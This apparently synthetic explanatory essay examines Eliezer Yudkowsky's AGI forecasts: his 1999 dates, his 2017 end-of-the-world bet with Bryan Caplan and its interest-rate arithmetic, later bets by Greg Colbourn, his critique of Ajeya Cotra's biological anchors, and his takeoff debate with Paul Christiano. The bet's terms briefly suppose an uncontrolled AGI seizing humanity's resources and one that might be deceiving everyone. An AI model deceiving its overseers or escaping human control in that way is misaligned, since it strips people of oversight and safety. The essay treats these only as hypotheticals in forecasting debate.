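# Yudkowsky's refusal to give numerical AGI timelines and the charge that his forecasts cannot be tested

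## Yudkowsky's early dates and his 2017 bet with Bryan Caplan

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI. He argues that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone, a case he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares made to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to people who say AI will destroy the world, calls Yudkowsky that community's "central figure". The title's charge of unfalsifiability is a common one against him. Critics say he predicts a catastrophe without saying when it will come or what will happen first, so no event could prove him wrong.

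Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, given as a year or as probabilities over years. Forecasters often summarize a timeline by its median year, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation could show it to be wrong. The claim that Halley's comet will be visible again in 2061 is merely untested, because people can check it that year. Much of the dispute over Yudkowsky is about whether his forecasts are unfalsifiable or merely untested.

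### Dates from the 1990s

Yudkowsky once gave dates. In his late 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he quotes a line he wrote in 1999, at nineteen: "The most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020". A seed AI is a program that improves itself, and transcendence is the point at which it surpasses human intelligence. In the same sentence he put "nanowar", a war fought with molecular nanotechnology, before 2015. Neither event happened.

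The other date people bring up is 2005, which is a weaker case because it was a goal rather than a forecast. Yudkowsky owned a T-shirt from a science fiction convention with "Singularity 2005" spray-painted on it, the Singularity being the moment when machines smarter than people take over the course of events. The roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted human-level AI for about 2010 by comparing the computing power of machines with that of the brain. Yudkowsky thought at the time that people were dying for lack of superintelligence, and he wanted to get there sooner. He later remembered his range in those years as 2005 to 2020, which he got by widening his real guess of 2008 to 2015 at both ends. The technology writer Kevin Kelly nonetheless listed him as a forecaster of 2005.

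The 2021 essay is a dialogue between Yudkowsky and other forecasters, some real and some invented. In it, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had read a draft, suggests that Yudkowsky ought to acknowledge his 1999 forecast. Yudkowsky does so reluctantly, because he dislikes people who get something wrong and then argue as though nobody else could do better, and he doesn't want his own failure used to argue that nobody can predict when AI will arrive. In his defense, he says that almost nobody in 1999 put probabilities on such forecasts. He doesn't use obscurity as an excuse, since people were already inviting him to colloquia on the subject and mentioning him in books.

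He also credits his younger self with being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", when a more dignified forecaster would have hidden behind a wide probability distribution centred on the same bad median. This is a fair point, but it is awkward for him because he declines to name any year later in the same essay, and a forecaster who names no year is harder to prove wrong than one who gives a wide distribution.

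Yudkowsky now thinks the right answer in 1999 was "I don't know", because Moravec's comparison with the brain was almost irrelevant to the date. He also shifts his private guesses a little later, having noticed that events come more slowly than he expects. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, later counted the early errors against him. A guess Yudkowsky made at nineteen is poor evidence about his judgement in his forties, and he has asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. Still, he has made at least one checkable, dated forecast about AI that turned out to be wrong.

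### The terms of the bet

In January 2017 he appeared to make another dated prediction. Bryan Caplan is an economist at George Mason University who keeps a public list of his bets and had not lost one. Caplan announced in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he had just sent Yudkowsky $100. In exchange, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned" AI (AI whose goals are not the ones people would want it to have) has not ended the world before 00:00 GMT on 1 January 2030.

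Caplan paid first because the loser of a bet ordinarily pays after the event, and if Yudkowsky is right, neither man will be alive to settle the bet. Yudkowsky has the use of Caplan's $100 in the meantime, and if the world doesn't end, he repays Caplan more than that.

Yudkowsky drafted the terms, and they are more careful than the sum would suggest. If the US government retires or distorts the consumer price index, the two men will agree on another measure or hand the question to a third party. If Caplan dies, the debt goes to his heirs. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt, provided that the inheritance is worth more than $200. Most of the drafting concerns what counts as the end of the world:

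| Situation at the deadline | Who wins |
| --- | --- |
| No AGI, and life goes on | Caplan |
| AGI exists, and biological humans still live on the Earth's surface | Caplan |
| AGI outside human control has taken most of the resources humanity could ever have used, but some biological humans still live on the surface | Caplan |
| The same, with no biological humans left on the surface | Yudkowsky |
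| Somebody built an AGI, thought it a great idea, and turned it loose, and it ended the world | Yudkowsky |
| Somebody in control of an AGI deliberately used it to end the world, in the way he or she intended | Caplan |
| Everything looks normal, but an AGI might be deceiving everyone | Caplan |

The third row is a real concession by Yudkowsky. He says he cares about humanity's "cosmic endowment", the matter and energy across the universe that our descendants could one day use. He made its fate the test for ambiguous cases, but let survivors override it because he thought Caplan cared about survivors. An AGI could therefore arrive in 2027, take over every government and kill most of the population, and Caplan would still win as long as a few people were left above ground.

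The bet is therefore about extinction before 2030, not about when AGI will arrive. Someone who was certain that AGI would arrive in 2029 and kill everyone in 2031 should take Caplan's side. The probability of "extinction by uncontrolled AGI before 2030" cannot be higher than the probability of "AGI before 2030", and it is lower for anyone who thinks AGI might arrive before 2030 but kill everyone later, or not at all.

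### What the odds imply

Two hundred dollars for one hundred would be even odds only if money earned no interest, but people often read the bet that way. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten about Yudkowsky's dispute with the philanthropic foundation Open Philanthropy over its AGI forecast, Scott Alexander wrote that Yudkowsky "gives Bryan Caplan 50-50 odds on 2030, albeit not totally seriously". Alexander was right that the bet was not totally serious.

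Suppose Yudkowsky cares only about the money, and let p be his probability that he wins. He gets $100 in 2017. With probability 1 − p he pays $200, in 2017 dollars, about 13 years later. If r is the yearly real interest rate (the rate after inflation), the present value of that expected payment is 200(1 − p)/(1 + r)^13. He breaks even when this equals $100, which gives

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

The answer is 50% at r = 0, about 35% at 2%, and about 27% at 3%. At 5.5% it is roughly zero, because money invested at that rate doubles in 13 years. Someone who thought AI posed no risk could take Caplan's $100, invest it at 5.5%, hand over the proceeds in 2030, and lose nothing.

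Caplan acknowledged this in his announcement, calling the bet "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday. In the comments under Caplan's original post, the economist Scott Sumner asked whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. He thought that, without the publicity, the bet was "really just a loan".

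The formula also gives only a minimum. If Yudkowsky had been betting purely for profit with a real interest rate of 2%, his acceptance would show that he put the chance of doom by 2030 above 35%, but not how far above. The minimum depends on his own interest rate. If he could otherwise borrow only at a real rate above 5.5%, Caplan's offer would be a cheaper loan whatever chance he gave to doom. Caplan also faces the risk that Yudkowsky won't pay. One commenter, Ted Sanders, thought the bet's value depended more on whether both men would remember it and bother to settle it than on interest rates or the end of the world.

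Yudkowsky said he wasn't betting to make money, although all of this assumes he was. In a comment of 17 January 2017 under the same post, he said he had made two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016 and lost both. He had bet against Donald Trump winning the presidency and, underestimating AI, against AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, winning its match with the champion Lee Sedol. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky proposed to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability and my amazing bet-losing ability" by getting Caplan to bet that the world would survive. The terms required Caplan to say publicly that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was using him to that end.

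It was a joke, then, and he added that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He then partly took this back, writing that one might draw conclusions from his gut feeling that survival to 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's luck. That is some evidence of pessimism about the 2020s, but an intuition about how much to wish for can't be turned into a probability.

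The size of the stake is also weak evidence that the bet reflected Yudkowsky's forecast. At a real rate of 2%, his promise to pay $200 in 2030 was worth about $155 in 2017. Since Caplan paid him $100 up front, the most he stood to lose was about $55 in 2017 dollars. Plenty of people would pay that for a good joke, or to publicize a cause they had worked on for most of their lives. Even a small stake can discipline a forecaster by putting his reputation at risk, but Yudkowsky said at the outset that the bet should not be read as a forecast.

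The common summary, that Yudkowsky bet on the world ending by 2030, is literally true but misleading, because he never said he expected doom by that date and the terms don't imply it. If Caplan collects in January 2030, people may also read too much into the result. It would count heavily against anyone who had been nearly sure of extinction by then, but only mildly against someone who had put the chance at 35%, since such a person expects to lose about two times in three.

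### Greg Colbourn's bets

Bets of the same design are more informative when the deadline is close, because interest then accounts for less of the price. Greg Colbourn has made two such bets. He is an investor who supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

The first was with Vasco Grilo, a donor who had been moving his giving from AI safety to animal welfare. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, as he set out on 4 June 2024 in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice, payable in January 2028. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% probability of bringing doom. Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction over the next decade at one in ten million.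 Assuming a 5% real return on his own investments, Grilo calculated that he would come out ahead only if he expected to receive at least 60% of the repayment. If Colbourn can also earn 5%, he breaks even at a 40% chance of never having to pay.

Colbourn said in the comments that he put that chance at about 50%, so the bet roughly matched his beliefs. He said he made the bet to show that he was serious, not for the money, and he thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do more good than twice as much in 2028. He would have been more comfortable with a five-year deadline but accepted the end of 2027 to get a first bet of this kind made.

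Commenters on Grilo's post raised two problems with the design. Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn could have borrowed the €10,000 and paid back about €15,000 after four years, which would have been better for him than the bet on his own assumptions. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and that a loan sends no signal. The other problem, which commenters credited to Yudkowsky, is that the prepayment only helps a pessimist who spends it. If he has to lock away enough to cover the repayment, he ties up €20,000 to receive €10,000. If he doesn't, the optimist has to trust him to repay a debt that he expects to die before settling.

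Colbourn's second bet is with Caplan, who announced it on 21 April in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026), spelling the name "Colburn". Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan calls these the same terms as in 2017. The two-for-one ratio is the same, but Colbourn must repay double in about 3.7 years, which is equivalent to borrowing at a real rate of about 21% a year. If the real interest rate is 2%, Colbourn breaks even at a 46% chance of doom. Even at 5.5% he needs a 39% chance, whereas Yudkowsky would have broken even at that rate with no chance of doom. If Colbourn's motive were financial, this bet would be real evidence of a belief about the 2020s. Given what he said in 2024 about signalling, it is weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests, though still stronger than a bet made as a joke.

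Caplan also says he has never met an "AI doomer" who was borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This seems too strong. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% and borrows massively has an even chance of surviving in financial ruin, and spending more doesn't bring proportionally more pleasure. Someone trying to prevent the catastrophe also has reasons to stay solvent. The lack of borrowing does suggest that doomers aren't nearly certain of doom within a few years, but the Caplan bet never committed Yudkowsky to that certainty.

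As of December 2026, all three bets are open. Grilo's comes due first, in January 2028. Caplan still considers the 2017 bet open, and any payment from Yudkowsky is not due for another three years. In April, Caplan said that because AI has developed much faster than most people expected, a doomer should think Caplan is more likely to lose now than when he made the bet.

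## What Yudkowsky said about dates in 2021, and why

Nine months after taking Caplan's $100, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that nobody can tell when AGI will arrive until it is almost here. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) carried an extract. The title alludes to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. A student alone in the room reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. As Grace (2021) restated his claim, no advance in AI will make it common knowledge that alarm about AGI is socially acceptable.

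The essay also argues that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible beyond "a one- or two-year horizon". In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argued that if the people doing the work couldn't see it coming, outsiders had little hope. He thought that not knowing how to build something feels much the same fifty years ahead as two years ahead. He didn't claim that "fifty years" is always wrong, since people also said it when it was true. Two famous cases show that experts can be badly wrong, but not how often they are.

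He had also once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. He concluded that people who called AGI distant had no model of progress behind the claim. This seems too harsh, because an unfamiliar question takes some thought, and a person can have good reasons for a long-range forecast without having short-range ones ready. His survey evidence is better. Researchers asked when machines could do every occupation gave a median of 121 years, while others, asked when machines could do every task, gave 44. Commenters pointed out that the first group had just estimated dates for particular jobs, which may have pushed its answer later. But a forecast that can shift by 77 years depending on the wording and order of the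 questions is of little use.

### Three factors, one graph

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, published on 1 December 2021, Yudkowsky gave a more exact account of why the date is so hard to get. He makes the arrival of AGI depend on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. His argument is in words, but it is easy to put in symbols. Let H(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the computing power AGI requires at that state of knowledge. AGI becomes possible in the first year in which

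H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

H rises over time. Knowledge also rises, since people seldom lose it, and R falls as knowledge rises. H and R should therefore cross eventually, which is why Yudkowsky is confident that AGI will come. Predicting when they cross requires all three functions, and he thinks only H has a usable graph.

He illustrates this with a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if this were exactly true, we would know that the danger was growing but not when the world would end, because nobody knows what the minimum is now.

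His main historical example is Moravec's forecast. Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second and projected that supercomputers would match it by 2010, which they did in 2008. He reasoned that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only seven years. Yudkowsky says Moravec got H almost exactly right but assumed a value for R.

Yudkowsky argues that the assumption was arbitrary by comparing computation with power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. We know enough about food, neurons and transistors to see that brains and chips use energy in unrelated ways, and he thinks we'd see the same about computation if we knew as much about it.

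The analogy is imperfect. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI systematically improved as its useful power consumption rose and had begun to do insect-like things at about an insect's power level. Computation has something like this record, so it is a better guide than electricity, but it can still be off by many orders of magnitude.

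Yudkowsky may also have misdescribed Moravec. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted a passage in which Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach the necessary power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Christiano read this as a forecast that AI would have large effects sometime between 2010 and 2030. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, relayed a line from Moravec's 1988 book that predicted "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Yudkowsky answered a related comment by suggesting that Moravec had revised his argument by 1998, after ten more years without AGI. If Moravec already meant the later dates in 1988, his forecast has not failed yet, and Yudkowsky loses the best example behind his subtitle, "The Trick That Never Works".

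### Cotra's biological anchors

The essay was mainly aimed at a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, on when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People in this dispute mostly treat its arrival and the arrival of AGI as the same event. Cotra's method, known as biological anchors, compares the computation needed to train such an AI with quantities from biology.

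Scott Alexander went through her numbers on Astral Codex Ten. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Cotra took the brain to perform about 10^15 FLOP per second and allowed a human-level AI ten times that. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system, and how much more depends on the "horizon", the time that passes before the system learns whether it acted well. She considered six possible training costs and weighted them by plausibility:

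| Anchor | Training cost in FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Computation in one human childhood | 10^24 | 5% |
| Computation in all animal evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| Human genome, treated as the AI's parameters | 10^33 | 10% |

The listed weights add up to 90%. At 2020 prices a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that. She got a 10% chance that training AGI would be affordable by 2031,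 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. He couldn't accuse her of ignoring advances in knowledge, because she assumed that better algorithms would regularly halve the computing power needed, so he attacked her estimate of the halving time. By his reckoning, it implied that AI methods had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006. If so, researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power could have matched anything AI did in 2021. He found this absurd, since the neural networks of 2006 didn't get much better when people made them bigger. He expected new methods to use computing power differently, not just to use less of it.

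Yudkowsky also mocked Cotra's 2020 forecast of about 2050 for fitting "Platt's law", named after the writer Charles Platt, which says that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future. He suspected that her adjustable assumptions had drifted toward a number that sounded reasonable.

The law holds only loosely. Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil both forecast about 22 years ahead. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts and found a poor match. When he dropped every forecast of a date after 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary, the match improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead.

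A constant interval can also come from sound reasoning. As a reader commented under *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect 20 more rolls at the start and still expect 20 more just before the last one. Forecasters waiting for a breakthrough that gives no warning could likewise be correct to say "thirty years" every time. This defence doesn't help Cotra much, though, because if AGI depends on measurable progress toward a threshold, the estimated wait should shrink over time.

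### The refusal

Yudkowsky did not offer a date of his own as an alternative to 2050. When the character who speaks for Open Philanthropy asks whether he too has an implicit median, Yudkowsky replies that he has not tried to force his brain to produce one. He adds that this is no defence, because he must have some implicit distribution or else be acting incoherently. Later in the dialogue he calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He fears that his "verbalized probabilities will be stupider than my intuitions" if he relies on them. He also worries about voicing what feelings he has, because AGI timelines are "not great for one's mental health" and other people seem to have "weaker immune systems" than his. He concedes, however, that his outward behaviour seems to reveal "a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050".

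The worry about mental health is a reason to keep a number private, but not to avoid having one. The worry about bad verbal probabilities explains why he might not have one, and is at least consistent with his view that nobody can estimate such numbers well. But without a number from him, other people have little basis for adjusting their own estimates. When Alexander was deciding in 2022 whether to shift his expectations, he complained on Astral Codex Ten that he was being asked to update toward "a black box with 'EARLY' scrawled on it".

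One other year, 2040, appears in the essay. Yudkowsky was sure that better methods than deep learning (training large neural networks on large amounts of data) were possible. If deep learning nevertheless produced the AI that ended the world, that would be because the world ended before anyone found a better method, which on his model meant "probably" before "say 2040(???)" (the question marks are his). The date is conditional on deep learning producing that AI, so it is not a forecast of AGI by 2040. He immediately added that he knew far less about the speed of progress than about what is possible in principle.

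Yudkowsky advised adopting "a general policy which doesn't get more than two years of warning", and expecting less than that without close attention to the signs. He allowed that someone who knew an unpublished technical secret might do better. But he thought anyone whose model was good enough to yield a year like 2050 should also be able to make bold predictions about nearer events. The Open Philanthropy character objects that giving a wide distribution doesn't take great skill at timing, and asks why Yudkowsky's own implicit median doesn't oblige him to make such predictions too. Yudkowsky answers that he trusts his own probabilities much less.

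### Why doubt doesn't mean a later date

Another invented character, Humbali, makes the more general argument that Yudkowsky is overconfident. Humbali says that because Yudkowsky expects AGI sooner than Cotra does, he puts more probability on each of the coming years, and that a narrower distribution is a more confident one. To allow for the chance that he is wrong, Humbali argues, Yudkowsky should spread his probability over more years, which would move his median later.

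Yudkowsky asks Humbali to consider someone whose median is 50,000 years away. Such a person looks extremely humble by this standard, since the distribution is enormously wide. But the same person must be nearly certain that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years. Yudkowsky puts this at 99%, and the exact figure depends on the shape of the distribution. It is 99% if every year up to 100,000 is equally likely. If AGI has the same small chance of arriving each year, the probability that it arrives within 1,000 years is

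1 − 2^(−1,000/50,000) ≈ 1.4%

which leaves 98.6% against. Humbali has to admit that this is overconfident.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary medians. Someone who moves a median from 2035 to 2050 becomes more confident that AGI won't come soon. Doubt about one's own model is a reason to widen the distribution, perhaps in both directions, but moving the median earlier or later requires some further fact. Yudkowsky had one such fact, his experience that events run slower than he guesses, and he had already adjusted for it.

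This is correct as a point about probability, but it doesn't show that his median was better than Cotra's. It also doesn't answer a different argument, that he should move toward her date because she and her colleagues had thought carefully about the question. He replied that he could defer to any number of groups, including everyone on Earth, and that he didn't regard these particular people as his epistemic peers. Readers who don't share his view of his own judgment have no reason to find this persuasive. He said explicitly that Open Philanthropy did not argue like Humbali.

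### Objections from the report's defenders

Karnofsky's main complaint was that Yudkowsky had misread Cotra's report as assuming that AGI would come from scaling up the deep learning of 2020. Cotra instead estimated when one expensive route to AGI would become affordable, reasoning that by then somebody would have taken that route or a cheaper one. This makes her date something like a soft upper bound, since new methods would only make AGI arrive sooner. She also thought there were reasons to expect a later date, and so treated the result as a central estimate.

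Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this. Such a bound holds only if the expensive route works, and he doubted it would because he suspected that GPT-type models would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that architecture probably would work, given decades of further innovation. Here they disagreed about AI itself, whereas much of the essay treats Cotra's error as one of logic.

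Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to both MIRI and Open Philanthropy, defended forecasting from computing power in the top-voted comment under Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. More computing power also helps researchers find better algorithms, because they can run more experiments. He argued that forecasters should consider computing power, labour and time together, but give most attention to the input that has changed most. If he is right, growth in knowledge partly follows growth in computing power, the one trend Yudkowsky agrees we can chart.

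Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, asked how this could be true when no realistic amount of computing power would let a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu replied that any given algorithm benefits from extra computing power only up to a point, and that new algorithms help largely by raising that point. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that modern chess programs beat old ones even on the same hardware. Christiano replied that modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the computation by far more than 1,000 times. By that measure hardware mattered more, but software looks far more important if the goal is the level of play of 2015, which the old programs basically can't reach on any amount of hardware. Kosoy's objection and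 Yudkowsky's 2006 example both involve a level of performance that old software can't reach in this way.

Later evidence partly supports Shulman. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the measured gain in efficiency to a few changes that help more at larger scales, roughly as he would expect. It also warns that different assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten, so Yudkowsky was right that this curve is hard to draw.

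In the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character raises an objection that Yudkowsky couldn't fully answer. Yudkowsky calls the 2050 estimate both uninformative and predictably too late, and the character asks how he can know which way it is wrong if it gives no information about when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky grants "some justice to that" and separates two claims. He thinks the biological method gives very little information about dates, and his own model leads him to believe that Cotra's dates are too late.

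The revised position is consistent, but its second half needs its own argument, which he gives in Cotra's terms. He argues that as people learn more about building AI, the computation required falls from the amount evolution used toward the amount needed to run one brain. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, had already lowered the estimate by ten orders of magnitude, and he expected it to fall further. He concedes that this is "nothing but a clever argument" for people who insist on biological comparisons. As Alexander noted in 2022, it is also a harder case to make than the historical one, because Moravec's error, as Yudkowsky tells it, was to expect AGI too early.

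### What happened to the estimate

By 2022, Cotra herself had moved her median to about 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) judged that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible" and asked where the model had gone wrong. AGI had not arrived, so he was comparing the model's forecast with newer forecasts and measured trends.

Most of Cotra's model had held up. She had been close on the growth of spending and the falling price of computation, and so had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her error was to expect algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, when they actually improved by about 200%. Her main source was a single study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She had slowed that rate down for caution, and had said openly that she had researched this part of the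 model least. Later work showed that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and image recognition at the 2012 level was an easy task.

In Cotra's model, computing power and algorithms together improved AI training 3.6-fold a year, but the actual rate was 10.7-fold. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so Cotra's middle anchor of 10^33 was ten orders of magnitude away in 2020. By a rough calculation, closing that gap takes 18 years at 3.6-fold a year but a little under ten at 10.7-fold, which gives 2030. A fuller recalculation by John Crox, using an updated version of Cotra's model and Epoch AI's measurements, also gave 2030. In 2022 Alexander had changed several of the assumptions at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This made the model look less sensitive to its assumptions than it was, because his changes partly cancelled out.

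Yudkowsky has not softened his criticism. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he wrote that Open Philanthropy had bad timelines, had reached them invalidly, and had controlled funding. Alexander's verdict is more favourable to Cotra. He had understood Yudkowsky to predict a change of method so large that no term for algorithmic progress could capture it, and he sees no such change so far. But he credits Yudkowsky with a sound argument that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning would pay off quickly or because researchers would find something better. It now looks like deep learning will be the reason.

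Correcting one number in Cotra's model would have brought its date close to what forecasters now expect, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's advice to discard the whole model. But he had criticized that number in 2021, writing that even an improvement within deep learning would make Cotra's calculations obsolete if it made costs halve faster than every two years. At a threefold gain per year, costs halve about every eight months.

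## Predictions that could be checked: the exchanges with Paul Christiano

Yudkowsky expects anyone who names a year for AGI to also make bold predictions about nearer events. In the autumn of 2021, Paul Christiano asked him for some predictions. They were discussing Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* in one of a series of online conversations MIRI hosted between Yudkowsky and other researchers (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky said that people who find such essays convincing get "caught flatfooted" when something like AlphaGo arrives. Christiano answered that nobody could say this without making some kind of prediction, and offered to bet on events up to 2025. They looked for a bet until late November and found one about a mathematics contest.

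### Two models of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expects it to be gradual, and in his essay he made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy grows by 3 or 4% a year, so it takes about 20 years to double. Doubling in four years needs growth of about 19% a year, which would be easy to notice.

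Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI with some extraordinary ability, someone will have built one that can do nearly the same thing. That earlier AI would be worth a fortune, so investors would have invested heavily in it and it would already have changed the economy.

In a follow-up conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano described this as a graph of how long each AI system would take to improve itself into a superintelligence without human help. He guessed that this time halves about once a year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so an AI that needs two hours would arrive about 13 years after one that needs two years, long after the slower one had finished. He expects AI to take over the work of improving AI once it does this as fast as people do. If AI's output had been doubling every year until then, the next doublings might take six months,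 then three. By that point he expects computer hardware and software, including the research behind them, to make up 10 to 20% of GDP.

Yudkowsky thinks AI self-improvement has a threshold, and he compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons produces k times as many in the next, there are k^n times as many after n generations. The reaction therefore dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1, so a small difference in k can change the outcome. With k = 0.999, only about 0.005% of the original number remain after 10,000 generations. With k = 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many.

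Yudkowsky's evidence that intelligence works like this is the human species. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain machinery but less than 10% of our impact on the world. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will select for it, so usefulness should increase more steadily. This is a good reason to distrust the analogy, but it isn't evidence that AI progress will be smooth. For that, Christiano relies on the history of computers, cars, solar panels and most other technologies, and he regards nuclear weapons as the most abrupt case that looks plausible. Yudkowsky thinks the same history also contains plenty of odd prototypes, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane, that came from outside the places getting most of the money.

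They also disagreed about the economy. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everyone died, because regulators and bureaucracies would block most uses of AI. He pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but must then wait for permission to sell it. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman answered by listing large sectors that regulation would not hold back much, including manufacturing, warehouses and software. Yudkowsky thought the list left out the disasters that happen in real history. Shulman replied that the historical growth figures already include a normal rate of disasters.

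Yudkowsky accepted Christiano's test, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as output doubling within a year. His view is falsifiable on this point, since a four-year doubling with everyone still alive would refute it. But nothing can confirm it in time to be useful. As Christiano told him, "you don't get to win until doom". Caplan got round this in their 2017 bet by paying Yudkowsky in advance, but nobody can give a forecaster a reputation for accuracy in advance.

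Christiano was also less committed to a slow takeoff than the debate might suggest. In the comments on a later conversation between him and Yudkowsky, he put about 30% on a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and 10 to 20% on something like the more extreme world that Yudkowsky describes.

### The search for a bet

When Christiano asked for predictions about the next few years, Yudkowsky said his more confident claims were about what happens after AI is well past human level, and that he expected turbulence before then. He instead asked what Christiano's view ruled out. Christiano said he was mostly making positive predictions, namely that AI would gradually become more valuable in many industries and that investment in it would rise fast.

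Yudkowsky had little reason to bet against Christiano's near-term forecasts. He described his own view as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Both men forecast the near future by extending existing trends, so their forecasts tended to match. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, concluded that they agreed on basically everything up to the jump that Yudkowsky expects, and so had nothing to bet on that would be resolved before the world ended.

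They came closest on economic growth. Christiano proposed that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He said that his model didn't rule out such growth, though it would sound much more like Christiano's view coming true.

In other cases they differed in how widely they spread their guesses. OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, had just appeared, and Christiano guessed that it would earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its revenue annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He suggested that Christiano could bet on a specific path while he himself bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted to bet instead on whether revenue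 would be above or below some figure.

Yudkowsky would probably have won. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2022 gives $160 million in 2026, and by then AI coding tools were earning billions. But somebody who backs every outcome except one should usually win, so winning wouldn't have shown that he predicted the growth.

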